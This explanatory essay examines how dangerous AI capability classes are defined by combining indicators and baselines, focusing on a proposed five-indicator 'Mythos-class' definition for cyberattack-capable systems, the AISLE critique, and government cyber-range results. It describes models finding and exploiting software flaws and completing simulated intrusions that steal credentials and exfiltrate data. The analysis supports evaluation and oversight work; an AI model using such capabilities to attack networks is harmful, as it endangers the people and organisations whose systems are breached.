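# Defining a dangerous AI capability class by several indicators together

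## Capability classes, thresholds and ways of combining indicators

A capability class is a set of AI systems grouped by what they can do, usually so that one rule or safeguard applies to all of them. The developer of a system in the class may have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, report test results to an authority, limit access to vetted users, or stop training until better safeguards exist. By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety policies that work roughly this way, and nine of the twelve policies contained explicit capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

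Defining a capability class requires indicators and thresholds to determine which systems belong to it. An indicator is one observable property of a system, such as a test result or a feature of its deployment. A threshold is the value or condition at which an indicator counts as satisfied. The simplest definition has one of each, such as a score above 50% on a named test. Such definitions become outdated quickly because models improve while the threshold stays fixed. Some authors therefore use definitions that require several indicators at once, or that compare a model with an earlier generation.

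### The harm, the capability and the test

Any definition of a dangerous capability class rests on a harm that people fear, a capability that would make the harm possible, and a test result that serves as evidence of the capability. Each can easily occur without the others. For biological weapons, the harm is an attack that kills thousands of people, and the capability is being able to guide an untrained person through making and releasing the agent. The evidence might be a score on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for smaller developers, gives scores on that test of 79% for a human expert and 73.1% for o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model. Yet OpenAI rated o1-preview only a medium risk, for the help it could give experts in planning known biological threats. A near-expert score on ProtocolQA does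 not show that a model could guide an untrained person through the whole process.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) distinguishes a dangerous capability from the tests used to detect it. The paper builds on "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. Capability X is the tripwire. It should rest on a plausible account of how very large harm would come about; Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Most tests that companies run are far easier than the tripwire. They are adequate as long as models fail them, since a model that cannot answer questions about pathogens surely cannot direct someone to make one. Once models pass, the developer learns almost nothing from the easy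 test. Karnofsky therefore proposes describing in advance a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For example, the model might lead an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing the weapon. Even a pass there would not prove the danger, because success in a laboratory exercise may not carry over to real conditions. He argues that the developer should then act as if the capability were present, because no harder test is available to show otherwise.

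A regulator could also try to limit harm directly instead of setting limits on capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold, which defines how likely and how severe a harm may be before the developer must act. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards become necessary.

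Risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds. They concern what people worry about, and they allow common units, so that a limit on expected deaths can be equally strict for cyberattacks and for pathogens. If a company sets two capability thresholds separately, they may allow quite different amounts of danger without anyone noticing. But nobody can yet reliably estimate how much a model adds to the chance of an attack, because that depends on how many people want to carry one out, how able they are and how well society has prepared. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a motive to produce low estimates.

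Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using risk thresholds indirectly. The company first sets the level of risk it will accept, then maps the paths from model abilities to harm, and then looks for the level of ability at which risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to train or release a model. They would use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, only as a first filter, because it is easy to measure but too loosely related to risk to base these decisions on.

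Companies have mostly written capability thresholds without first setting how much risk they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Microsoft defends verbal thresholds, arguing that they stay flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. A verbal description does not go out of date when a new model appears, but two readers can apply it differently, and the company usually decides how to apply it. A threshold based on a test score is easier to apply consistently, but new models can make it out of date.

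### One score as the boundary

Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, based the threshold in its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy on LiveCodeBench, a test in which a model writes programs to solve competitive-programming problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* page lists 1,055 of these problems. According to the policy text reproduced by METR, once a Magic model exceeds 50% accuracy on the test at the end of a training run, the company must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops models substantially further or releases that model to the public. If adequate evaluations are not ready by then, Magic must halt development until they are. The 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* mentioned Magic's promise to evaluate frontier coding models before deploying them, and METR still listed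 the policy, including the 50% threshold, in December 2025.

Magic's 50% threshold on LiveCodeBench was sensible for its time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's leading models in mid-2024, scored 48.8% on problems from that April and May, so 50% roughly matched the level of a strong competitor. Crossing the threshold obliged Magic to prepare tests, a modest burden in return for an early warning. Two years later, the threshold did little to distinguish between models. Microsoft AI (2026) reported 87.7% for MAI-Thinking-1, which it places among the strongest models of similar size. Microsoft used version 6 of the benchmark, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the different problems probably don't explain a gap of almost forty points.

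Stanford AIMS Lab marks LiveCodeBench as unsaturated, meaning that scores are still low enough for the test to distinguish between models. A threshold can thus become outdated well before its test does. It can also be ambiguous from the start, because different tests can have nearly the same name. In June 2025, researchers from eight universities released LiveCodeBench Pro, with 584 problems from programming contests. PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* reports that frontier models without external tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. A model could therefore score far above Magic's threshold on LiveCodeBench and zero on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro.

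A coding score may also fail to track biological risk, whichever version of the test is used. Magic's policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy and sustain themselves, and potentially biological weapons. A coding score is fair evidence about the first two. It is informative about biology only if skill in programming and skill in biology rise together, which they would not do if a developer trained mainly on biological data.

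Harder tests have stayed hard for less time than one might expect. ARC-AGI-3, run by the nonprofit foundation ARC Prize, puts models into unfamiliar environments that people can solve. The foundation's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that the best frontier model scored about half a percent when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%, and 99% with a different harness, the layer that connects the model to the test, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the technology company noze. The harness is part of the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. With a threshold at 75%, the same model would fall outside the class with one harness and inside it with the other. Whoever writes such a threshold therefore has to specify the harness too, or accept the highest score that anyone obtains.

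When Epoch AI, a research institute, launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 as a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). In September, a little over a year after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The change of problems makes the two scores harder to compare, but it does not explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could get credit for any of them, the early 5% would amount to only about 9% of the sound ones.

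A class should gain members when ability really jumps, so a sudden rise is not by itself a defect in the class boundary. But the next few models all score near the top of the test, which then cannot show whether they are slightly or vastly more capable than the first model to cross the boundary.

### A list of scores

METR's template lets developers whose models trail the leading ones rely on cheap evaluations if three conditions all hold. The model must score below every threshold in a table of general tests (question-answering, mathematics and programming). It must also score below every threshold in a table of hazard-related tests, which includes ProtocolQA and tests of coding and of finding software flaws. Finally, the developer must not have trained the model specially on chemical or biological data. METR leaves the threshold scores blank and prints reference results beside them, so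 that each developer can choose thresholds safely below the frontier of early 2024.

If a model reaches any one of the listed scores, the lighter treatment ends and the developer must test for the hazardous capabilities themselves, for instance by comparing how non-experts do with and without the model on safe tasks that resemble weapons work. The developer must repeat the full evaluation at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one it evaluated.

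This fixes the narrowness of Magic's threshold, because a model that is weak at programming but strong at biology can no longer stay below the limit. The thresholds still become outdated, however. Every figure in the tables refers to early 2024, and one high score is enough to rule out light treatment, so the set of models that qualify for it can only shrink as ordinary models improve. Some of the tests left little room for improvement even then. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 91.0% on HumanEval, the programming test in the general table. To address this, METR lets the developer change the tests and scores if a committee approves the change and the developer publishes it. The developer therefore writes its own thresholds, though outsiders can at least see each revision.

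### Four rules for combining indicators

Suppose a definition has *n* indicators and a system satisfies *m* of them. Under a **joint definition**, the system belongs to the class only if *m* = *n*, and under an **any-of definition**, it belongs if *m* ≥ 1. A **count rule** requires *m* ≥ *k* for some stated *k*, such as three of five. The joint and any-of definitions are its two extremes, *k* = *n* and *k* = 1. A **composite index** replaces the separate thresholds with a single cut-off on a combined score, usually a weighted average, so strength on some tests can offset weakness on others. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one "AGI Score" between 0 and 100% (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The Epoch Capabilities Index is another composite.

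A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. A model has taken five tests, each scored out of 100 with a threshold of 60. The first test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack skills.

| Test | Score | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a cyber range | 66 | yes |
| Finding flaws in software | 62 | yes |
| Writing software | 61 | yes |
| Correcting biology protocols | 30 | no |
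| Carrying out AI research | 21 | no |

The results never change in what follows, only the rule.

| Rule | Requirement | The model has | In the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | all five thresholds | three | no |
| Any-of | at least one threshold | three | yes |
| Count | at least three thresholds | three | yes |
| Composite | an average of at least 60 | an average of 48 | no |

A second invented model, which scores 98, 95, 58, 52 and 47 on the same tests, reverses two of the verdicts. It meets only two thresholds, so it now fails the count rule, but its average of 70 qualifies it under the composite index. When the same cut-off applies to every test and to the average, the composite is always at least as lenient as requiring every threshold and at least as strict as requiring only one. This is because a system that reaches 60 on every test must average at least 60, and a system that averages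 at least 60 must reach 60 on at least one test. The composite and the count rule have no such fixed order of strictness.

The rules also respond differently to small changes in a score. If the first model had scored 59 in writing software instead of 61, it would have dropped out of the count-rule class, but its average would have fallen by less than half a point. Using a different harness could easily change a score by two points.

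The right verdict depends on which harm is being assessed. The first model's poor biology is irrelevant to someone worried about cyberattacks, and a definition that required passing all five tests would miss a model that is competent at cyberattacks but cannot correct a laboratory protocol. That joint definition is better suited to singling out systems that are dangerous in every tested area. In general, requiring more indicators means missing more dangerous systems and including fewer harmless ones. Many authors would do better to combine the rules, setting a joint requirement for each path to harm and classing a model as dangerous if it meets the requirement for any path. Google DeepMind's policy comes close to this. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities the model would need.

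Whether it is cautious to require several indicators together also depends on which class the rule defines. METR's template is a joint definition of the models that need little scrutiny, since they must satisfy every condition. It is therefore also an any-of definition of the models that need more, since failing one condition is enough. Adding a test to a joint definition makes the class harder to qualify for, so the policy becomes stricter if the class is the safe models and laxer if it is the dangerous ones.

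### Pinned and rolling baselines

A threshold can be a comparison with earlier systems instead of a score. In such a comparison, a **pinned baseline** is a named earlier generation or period that stays fixed. OpenAI uses one for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A **rolling baseline** is the generation just before the model being assessed, so it changes with every release.

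Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced, used something similar to a rolling baseline. Anthropic had to run a comprehensive assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one to receive one. This was also an any-of rule, since either of two conditions was enough: a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements.

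Comparing each new model with the last *assessed* model, rather than the last *released* one, means that several smaller increases in effective compute can together trigger a comprehensive assessment. If every release doubles effective compute, the second release after an assessment reaches the factor of four, leaving aside the six-month condition. If each model were compared only with the previous release, none would reach that factor, and the fifth release would have 32 times the starting effective compute without a single comprehensive assessment along the way.

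Either baseline can still be used after a particular test saturates, because the developer can repeat the comparison on a harder one. With a pinned baseline, nearly every new model will eventually fall into the class if models keep improving, since it will be far better than the tools of 2021. This is appropriate if the danger doesn't depend on what other models can do. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is no safer because many others can do the same. With a rolling baseline, a model belongs to the class if it is a large step beyond its predecessor, so a later model could be more dangerous in every respect and still be excluded because it improved on its predecessor by only a small step. Rolling comparisons are therefore better for deciding when to test again, which is how Anthropic used its own, than for deciding what counts as dangerous.

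Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to what others have already released, and they warn that this could weaken standards across companies. Each company can truthfully report that its new model adds little to the existing danger, even as the danger grows with every release.

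## The five-indicator definition of a Mythos-class system

*Detection and Mitigation of Mythos-Class Frontier Model Capabilities* (Campbell, 2026) proposes a definition for AI systems that are dangerous because of their skill at cyberattack. The definition combines five indicators, one of which is a comparison with earlier models. Robert Campbell, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, posted it as a preprint on 30 April 2026, without peer review. The definition takes up about two of the paper's 41 pages, most of which describe defences.

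### From product name to category label

The name "Mythos-class" comes from Anthropic, which announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic believed the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It limited access to the partners in Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software, and some forty other organisations, and did not plan a general release. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), uses the phrase "Mythos-class models" for systems that the company hoped its users could one day deploy safely, but does not define the phrase.

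Outsiders adopted the phrase "Mythos-class" unevenly. Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security start-up AISLE, used it the same week in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a post disputing how exceptional the model was. Campbell names five other adopters, including the consultancy Bain, the World Economic Forum and the security company CrowdStrike, but the evidence for these three is weak. The World Economic Forum's *Anthropic's Mythos moment* (2026) uses "systems like Mythos" but never "Mythos-class". Bain's *Claude Mythos and AI cybersecurity wake up call*, at least in its August 2026 version, uses only "AI models with similar capabilities". The CrowdStrike report that Campbell cites came out on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model.

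By late June, "Mythos-class" was in use as a general term. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos reveals about the future of cybersecurity* advises companies to use "Mythos-class capability" when they repair their own software. Anthropic kept the label for its own products. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable 5, which came out on 9 June with safeguards against hacking, as the company's first Mythos-class model for general use. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) also calls it "Mythos-tier". The phrase can thus mean either a level in Anthropic's product range or, as Campbell defines it, a kind of system that any developer might build.

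### The five indicators

Campbell defines a Mythos-class system as a deployed AI system that satisfies five indicators together. He grants that none of the five is new, but in his view 2026 is the first year in which all of them are available at once in systems that people can deploy at scale. The definition applies to the deployed model together with its software and access rules, so the same model can belong to the class in one deployment and not in another.

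The capability indicator concerns skill at cyberattack. The system must exceed the best models of the previous generation by enough to change how defenders assess the threat. Campbell names a suite of tests:

- the multi-step cyber ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, especially "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network
- AIRTBench, on attacking systems autonomously to expose their weaknesses
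- PACEbench, on practical exploitation of software flaws
- Cybench, a collection of security tasks
- CTI-REALM, but only where reasoning about threat intelligence is in scope

He then sets two levels. A system is at Amber if it approaches the previous generation's ceiling on three or more of the tests. It is at Red if it equals or exceeds that ceiling on five or more, or if an independent evaluation shows it completing, from start to finish, a multi-step range that used to take human experts tens of hours. Campbell measures against the previous generation rather than fixed scores so that nobody has to reset the thresholds every time a model sets a record.

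The scaffold indicator requires software that gives the model access to files, a network, code execution and outside services, and that lets it correct its own mistakes over several steps. An assessor checks this by inspecting the configuration. Campbell includes this indicator because the scaffold determines how much of its theoretical ability a model can use without human help.

A system satisfies the access-pattern indicator if people outside a vetted group of partners can use it. This can happen if the weights are open, the vendor sells the system widely, or someone gains access through stolen credentials, a compromised supplier or an insider. The evidence comes from inspecting how users reach the system, reviewing records of where its components came from, and checking whether open weights are available.

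Autonomy depth is the largest number of consecutive steps a system can take before a person checks its work. A system meets Campbell's threshold if it can run chains of tens of steps, with branching and self-correction, before any output reaches a supervisor. He argues that human supervision comes too late to be useful for chains of that length. The assessor looks at the settings of the agent loop, the program that repeatedly prompts the model for an action, carries it out and returns the result. Campbell also accepts benchmark results as evidence.

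Persistence means that the system carries information from one session into the next. An assessor checks for it by inspecting the system's memory, its retrieval of stored material and its record of goals. Campbell is concerned that an attacker could use persistence to pursue one objective for weeks, when misuse would otherwise end with the session. The damage may then already have been done by the time anyone notices a suspicious session.

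### Why the class might outlive the product

A product name covers one company's models and offers no way to decide whether a rival's model is equally dangerous. Campbell expects rivals to catch up, including open-weight models through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If the class is defined by measurable properties, an assessor can classify any new system, whoever built it, even after Mythos Preview is obsolete. The relative capability threshold is also meant to keep the definition usable over time, because it rises as models improve.

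There is good reason to define the class by properties rather than names, but such a definition can remain usable long after it has stopped separating dangerous systems from ordinary ones. The scaffold, autonomy and persistence indicators concern features that a system either has or lacks, so test scores cannot make them outdated. However, once nearly every product has a feature, checking for it no longer narrows the class. The capability indicator avoids this problem by changing as the field advances, but it relies on a handful of named tests, and the definition contains no procedure for replacing one that saturates.

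### Counting to Red

To reach Red by the count, a system must match the old ceiling on five tests, but only four in the suite always apply: the AISI ranges, AIRTBench, PACEbench and Cybench. Campbell's summary table lists only these four as sources of measurement. The fifth is threat intelligence, and when it is out of scope, no system can reach Red this way, however capable it is. Even when it is in scope, a system must match the old ceiling on every test in the suite. An assessor could avoid this problem by counting each AISI range as a separate test, but Campbell does not say whether that is allowed, and several similar ranges could then decide the outcome.

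The fifth test, CTI-REALM, is also an odd one to depend on. According to its full title in Campbell's reference list, it measures how well agents write rules for detecting attacks, which is a defender's task. A model that was very good at breaking into networks but poor at writing detection rules would therefore not reach Red by the count.

The word "equals" causes a different difficulty. Under the indicator's opening sentence, a Mythos-class system must exceed the previous generation by a margin that matters, but a system can reach the Red level by only matching it. Suppose the best earlier scores on the five tests were 40, 55, 60, 35 and 70. A new model with exactly those scores would be at Red. So would an older model that held all five records, since it equals its own scores, but neither model qualifies under the opening sentence.

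One practical reason to include "equals" is that no model can exceed a perfect score. Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*, an unsigned web page and therefore weak evidence, reports that Mythos solved all of Cybench. If Mythos counts as the previous generation, later models can at best tie with it on that test. Requiring a higher score would make the test impossible to pass, while allowing a tie admits every model that solves all of Cybench. Campbell could have replaced the saturated test and kept the requirement of a clear margin.

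Completing a range is a fixed achievement, so it does not fit Campbell's stated reason for avoiding absolute scores. A later model that completes "The Last Ones" is at Red even if the feat has become routine. Like a pinned baseline, this rule suits a danger that does not depend on what other models can do, but it differs from comparison with the previous generation. Campbell also does not specify which models count as the previous generation or how reliably a system must complete the range. A system that succeeds once in ten attempts and one that succeeds in all ten would both demonstrate completion, though the second would be far more useful to an attacker.

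The summary table keeps the comparison with earlier models in its description of the capability indicator but omits it from the threshold. The table calls its thresholds illustrative and gives two conditions for capability: completing a long range, and producing working exploits against patched targets without training for the particular exploit. Only a semicolon joins these conditions, so a reader cannot tell whether a system must meet both, and the Amber and Red levels omit the exploit condition. Campbell also never states which colour satisfies the indicator. It has to be Red, because a system that merely approaches the old ceiling has not exceeded it. Amber is therefore an early warning that does not affect whether a system belongs to the class.

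### What ordinary agents already satisfy

An agent product for programmers typically reads and writes files, runs code, calls outside services, retries when something fails and works through long chains of steps. Many such products also remember earlier sessions. A product with all of these features satisfies the scaffold, autonomy and persistence indicators even if it is poor at cyberattacks. Campbell similarly says that scaffolds used to be custom-built for research demonstrations and are now standard in production systems.

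The three indicators also overlap. The scaffold indicator already requires file access and self-correction. An agent that can write notes to a file and read them next week has persistence, provided the file survives between sessions. An agent that can correct itself over several steps needs only a higher step limit to reach tens of steps. The capability indicator also overlaps with these. To complete a 32-step range without help, a model needs tools, a loop that lets it retry, and permission to continue for a long time without a human check. A system that reaches Red this way has therefore shown most of what the scaffold and autonomy indicators require, at least in the configuration the testers used.

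These indicators still exclude a strong model that its vendor offers only as a chat window, with no tools or memory. But if the vendor also sells the bare model through an API, a customer can add tools and memory, and the customer's system may then qualify as Mythos-class even though the vendor's chat product does not. The same applies to open weights, which have no scaffold or memory until someone adds them. A rule that bound only Mythos-class systems would therefore often apply to whoever assembled the system rather than to the developer who trained the model.

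For systems that have the usual agent features, membership depends on capability and access. Four hypothetical deployments show the effect.

| Deployment | Capability | Scaffold | Access | Autonomy | Persistence | In the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier agent, vetted partners only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| The same agent on general sale | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
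| Agent on general sale, built on a weaker model | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Strong open-weight model, downloaded but not set up | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

Campbell's definition requires the indicators jointly, but the rubric he provides for applying it connects conditions with "or". The rubric grades systems Green, Amber or Red at several stages. Before deployment, a system is Red if its capability is at Red, its scaffold supports long autonomous operation, or people outside a vetted group can use it. A weak chatbot that anyone can buy is therefore Red on access alone, although it is far from Mythos-class. A warning system may reasonably cover more systems than a definition, but Campbell presents the rubric as a way to classify systems against the five indicators, and the two give different results.

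He also acknowledges as a limitation that each operator sets the rubric's thresholds from its own operating data, so two operators facing comparable threats may grade their systems differently. This weakens the claim that membership depends on measurable properties, because two operators can measure the same property and set different thresholds for it.

### When access changes from outside

The restricted agent in the first row of the table resembles Mythos Preview as it was in April 2026. Anthropic limited that model to vetted organisations, so it failed the access indicator unless someone had gained unauthorised access. On a strict reading, Campbell's definition therefore excluded the model the class is named after at the time he published it. He does not seem to have intended this, since he credits the release of Mythos Preview with establishing the category.

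Whether the exclusion is a mistake depends on what the class is for. A hospital that wants to know which systems strangers could turn against it has good reason to care about access. But a regulator that wants developers to guard their weights against theft needs a class that includes restricted models, whose weights are worth guarding because outsiders don't yet have them. A rule tied to Campbell's class would begin to apply only after a thief had succeeded. Even then the developer might not know, because stolen credentials can satisfy the access indicator in secret, in which case no inspection would reveal that the system had joined the class.

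Campbell calls the class a moving target. A system that satisfies four indicators joins the class once it satisfies the fifth, and he notes that this often happens because of a change outside the system. For example, he says the access indicator changes when an open-weight equivalent appears. If company A keeps its model behind strict controls and company B releases the weights of an equally capable model, then on Campbell's account A's system now satisfies the access indicator. But his test for that indicator is whether people outside a vetted group can invoke *the system*, and they still cannot invoke A's.

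It would be simpler to classify B's model once someone has deployed it with tools and memory, and leave A's status unchanged. B's release matters to A's customers and everyone else because it gives attackers an alternative, so A's controls become less useful for keeping the ability out of attackers' hands. A's system is still no more dangerous than it was before. Campbell is right that operators should reassess their exposure whenever a strong open-weight model appears, but they can do this without treating their own system as if it had changed.

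### AISLE's objection

Fort made the best-known challenge to the idea of a special Mythos class within two days of Anthropic's announcement. He argues that the advantage in AI cybersecurity lies in the system around the model. That system selects the code to examine, checks the results and discards mistakes. Fort's company, AISLE, builds such systems, so it has a commercial interest in his conclusion. He supports his argument with tests on vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do.

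One was a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the operating system FreeBSD. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Fort extracted the function that contained the flaw and gave it to eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight. He told them that the function handled credentials arriving over a network and that the sender controlled a length value. Each model got a single request and could not use tools or run code. All eight found the overflow. The smallest uses 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

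The models' results differed much more on a 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Understanding this flaw requires reasoning about how very large numbers wrap around when a computer compares them. One of eight models, which uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, reconstructed the complete flaw, and another reconstructed part of it. A model that had correctly rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw classified the OpenBSD code as safe. On a simple exercise with a few lines of Java, some small models beat much larger ones. Fort concludes that ability in this field is "jagged", with no model best at everything.

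Fort acknowledges that the models had far more help than Mythos did. They received the right function, often with a hint such as to consider wraparound. A tool that starts from a whole codebase has to find that function first, so he treats the results as an upper limit on what the models could do in a fully autonomous search. He argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way, and that AISLE's and Anthropic's scaffolds both do. That is plausible, but these experiments did not include a scaffold. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts more weight on the help and says the models even received a description of the vulnerability to look for.

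A reader then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still called it vulnerable. Fort repeated the check and published the results. Six models each examined the repaired code three times, and 12 of the 18 answers were false alarms. The smallest model had found the real flaw on all three attempts, but it also reported a flaw in the repaired code on all three. Its verdicts therefore did not distinguish the flawed function from the repaired one, even though it had correctly calculated how much memory was left before the overflow. Fort takes the false alarms as further evidence that the surrounding system matters, since something has to filter them out. They also show that finding the flaw in the unrepaired code was a weaker achievement than "eight out of eight" suggests.

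Fort did not test whether the models could carry out an attack. When he asked how they would fit an attack of more than 1,000 bytes into about 300, several offered plausible ideas, but none proposed Mythos's method of splitting the attack across 15 requests. He accepts that Mythos may be distinctive in this kind of invention. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which covers his post and a second critical report, notes that both leave room for a Mythos advantage in building usable attacks. In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that AISLE's full system matches Mythos at discovering unknown flaws while using widely available models, and that the maintainers of the affected software confirmed every finding. This is closer to the evidence he needs, but it comes from AISLE itself and concerns discovery rather than attack.

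### Campbell's reply

Campbell accepts AISLE's evidence but rejects the inference that warnings about Mythos-class systems are exaggerated because other models can do the same things. He answers that his class was never tied to one vendor and requires capability together with a scaffold, open access, autonomy and persistence. If small open-weight models can match Mythos inside a good scaffold, then more systems can satisfy the access indicator, and restricting access to one company's model will not protect anyone for long. He adds that he and Fort agree on the main point, which is to assess the whole system.

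This rebuts the narrow claim that the threat is overstated because Anthropic has no monopoly, since Campbell never meant the class to have only one member.

But Campbell misdescribes the evidence he accepts, and so concedes much more than Fort demonstrated. He reports that AISLE used the model with 3.6 billion active parameters, in a comparable scaffold, to recover twelve flagship vulnerabilities from an Anthropic release. Fort actually wrote that AISLE's own system had found all twelve vulnerabilities in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The small model examined isolated functions without any scaffold, and it found the FreeBSD flaw but failed on the OpenBSD one.

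He also brings the wrong indicator into the argument. The dispute was about whether open-weight models were capable enough, since nobody doubted that outsiders could use them. Fort's tests don't settle that by Campbell's standard, because they included neither a cyber range nor any of the other tests in his suite. A week after the release of the open-weight model Kimi 2.7 Code, Lawfare reported that such models were speeding up the work of expert attackers but that nobody could simply ask one to run a fully automated campaign. Such a model reduces the effort an attack takes, but it isn't the open-weight equivalent that Campbell's reply assumes.

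If AISLE's results were as strong as Campbell believes, they would create a problem for his capability indicator, because models already available when Anthropic announced Mythos would have matched Mythos once they had a suitable scaffold. Mythos would not have exceeded the previous generation by much, and it would differ mainly in having a scaffold, which ordinary agent products also have. Campbell can avoid this problem only by specifying whether the previous generation's ceiling is the best score older models achieved in the scaffolds their testers happened to use or the best score they could reach in the strongest scaffold available today.

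A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3, and nothing suggests that scores on cyber ranges depend on it less. If testers compare a new model in a new scaffold with old scores from an old scaffold, the apparent jump may come from the scaffold rather than the model. Campbell's view that the system is the right thing to assess is sensible, but it commits him to rerunning the older models in the new scaffold before calling anything a step beyond them.

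## Which later models the five-indicator definition includes

By December 2026, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, enough newer models existed to see how Campbell's definition classifies them. The most useful evidence comes from "The Last Ones", the AISI range that he singles out in his capability indicator. A system that completes it is at Red regardless of its other scores, and AISI has tested models from several companies on it with the same 100-million-token limit.

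### Results on "The Last Ones"

The range simulates a company network of about 20 machines divided into four separate sections, or subnets. According to The Decoder, the model starts without login credentials and must find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. The final task is to copy sensitive data out of that database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The paper also describes AISI's original set-up, a standard agent loop with the tools of Kali Linux, a security-testing operating system. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, the software condensed the earlier part.

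Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished the range. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which finished the range in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it.

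Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the stronger checkpoint as the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. The three-in-ten figure, which Campbell also uses, therefore understates the capabilities of the model those partners had.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the range in two of ten attempts in AISI's first report on the model, at the end of April, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI gave the figure as three of ten in its May post and didn't explain the difference. Two Chinese open-weight models came later. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, reached step 11 on average. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July, reached step 17 on average and finished once, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation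 (CAISI). By August, four closed models had also finished the range, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts, but AISI and CAISI don't name them.

| Model | Weights | Completed attempts | Average step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | closed | 6 of 10 | – |
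| GPT-5.5, April report | closed | 2 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5, May report | closed | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Ten attempts per model are too few to separate models with similar success rates. If two models were equally likely to finish, and nine of their twenty combined attempts succeeded, a given one of them would lead by at least six to three nearly one time in five. The gap between the two Mythos checkpoints is probably real, because the newer one also solved Cooling Tower and did better on other tests, but the gap between two in ten and three in ten could easily be luck.

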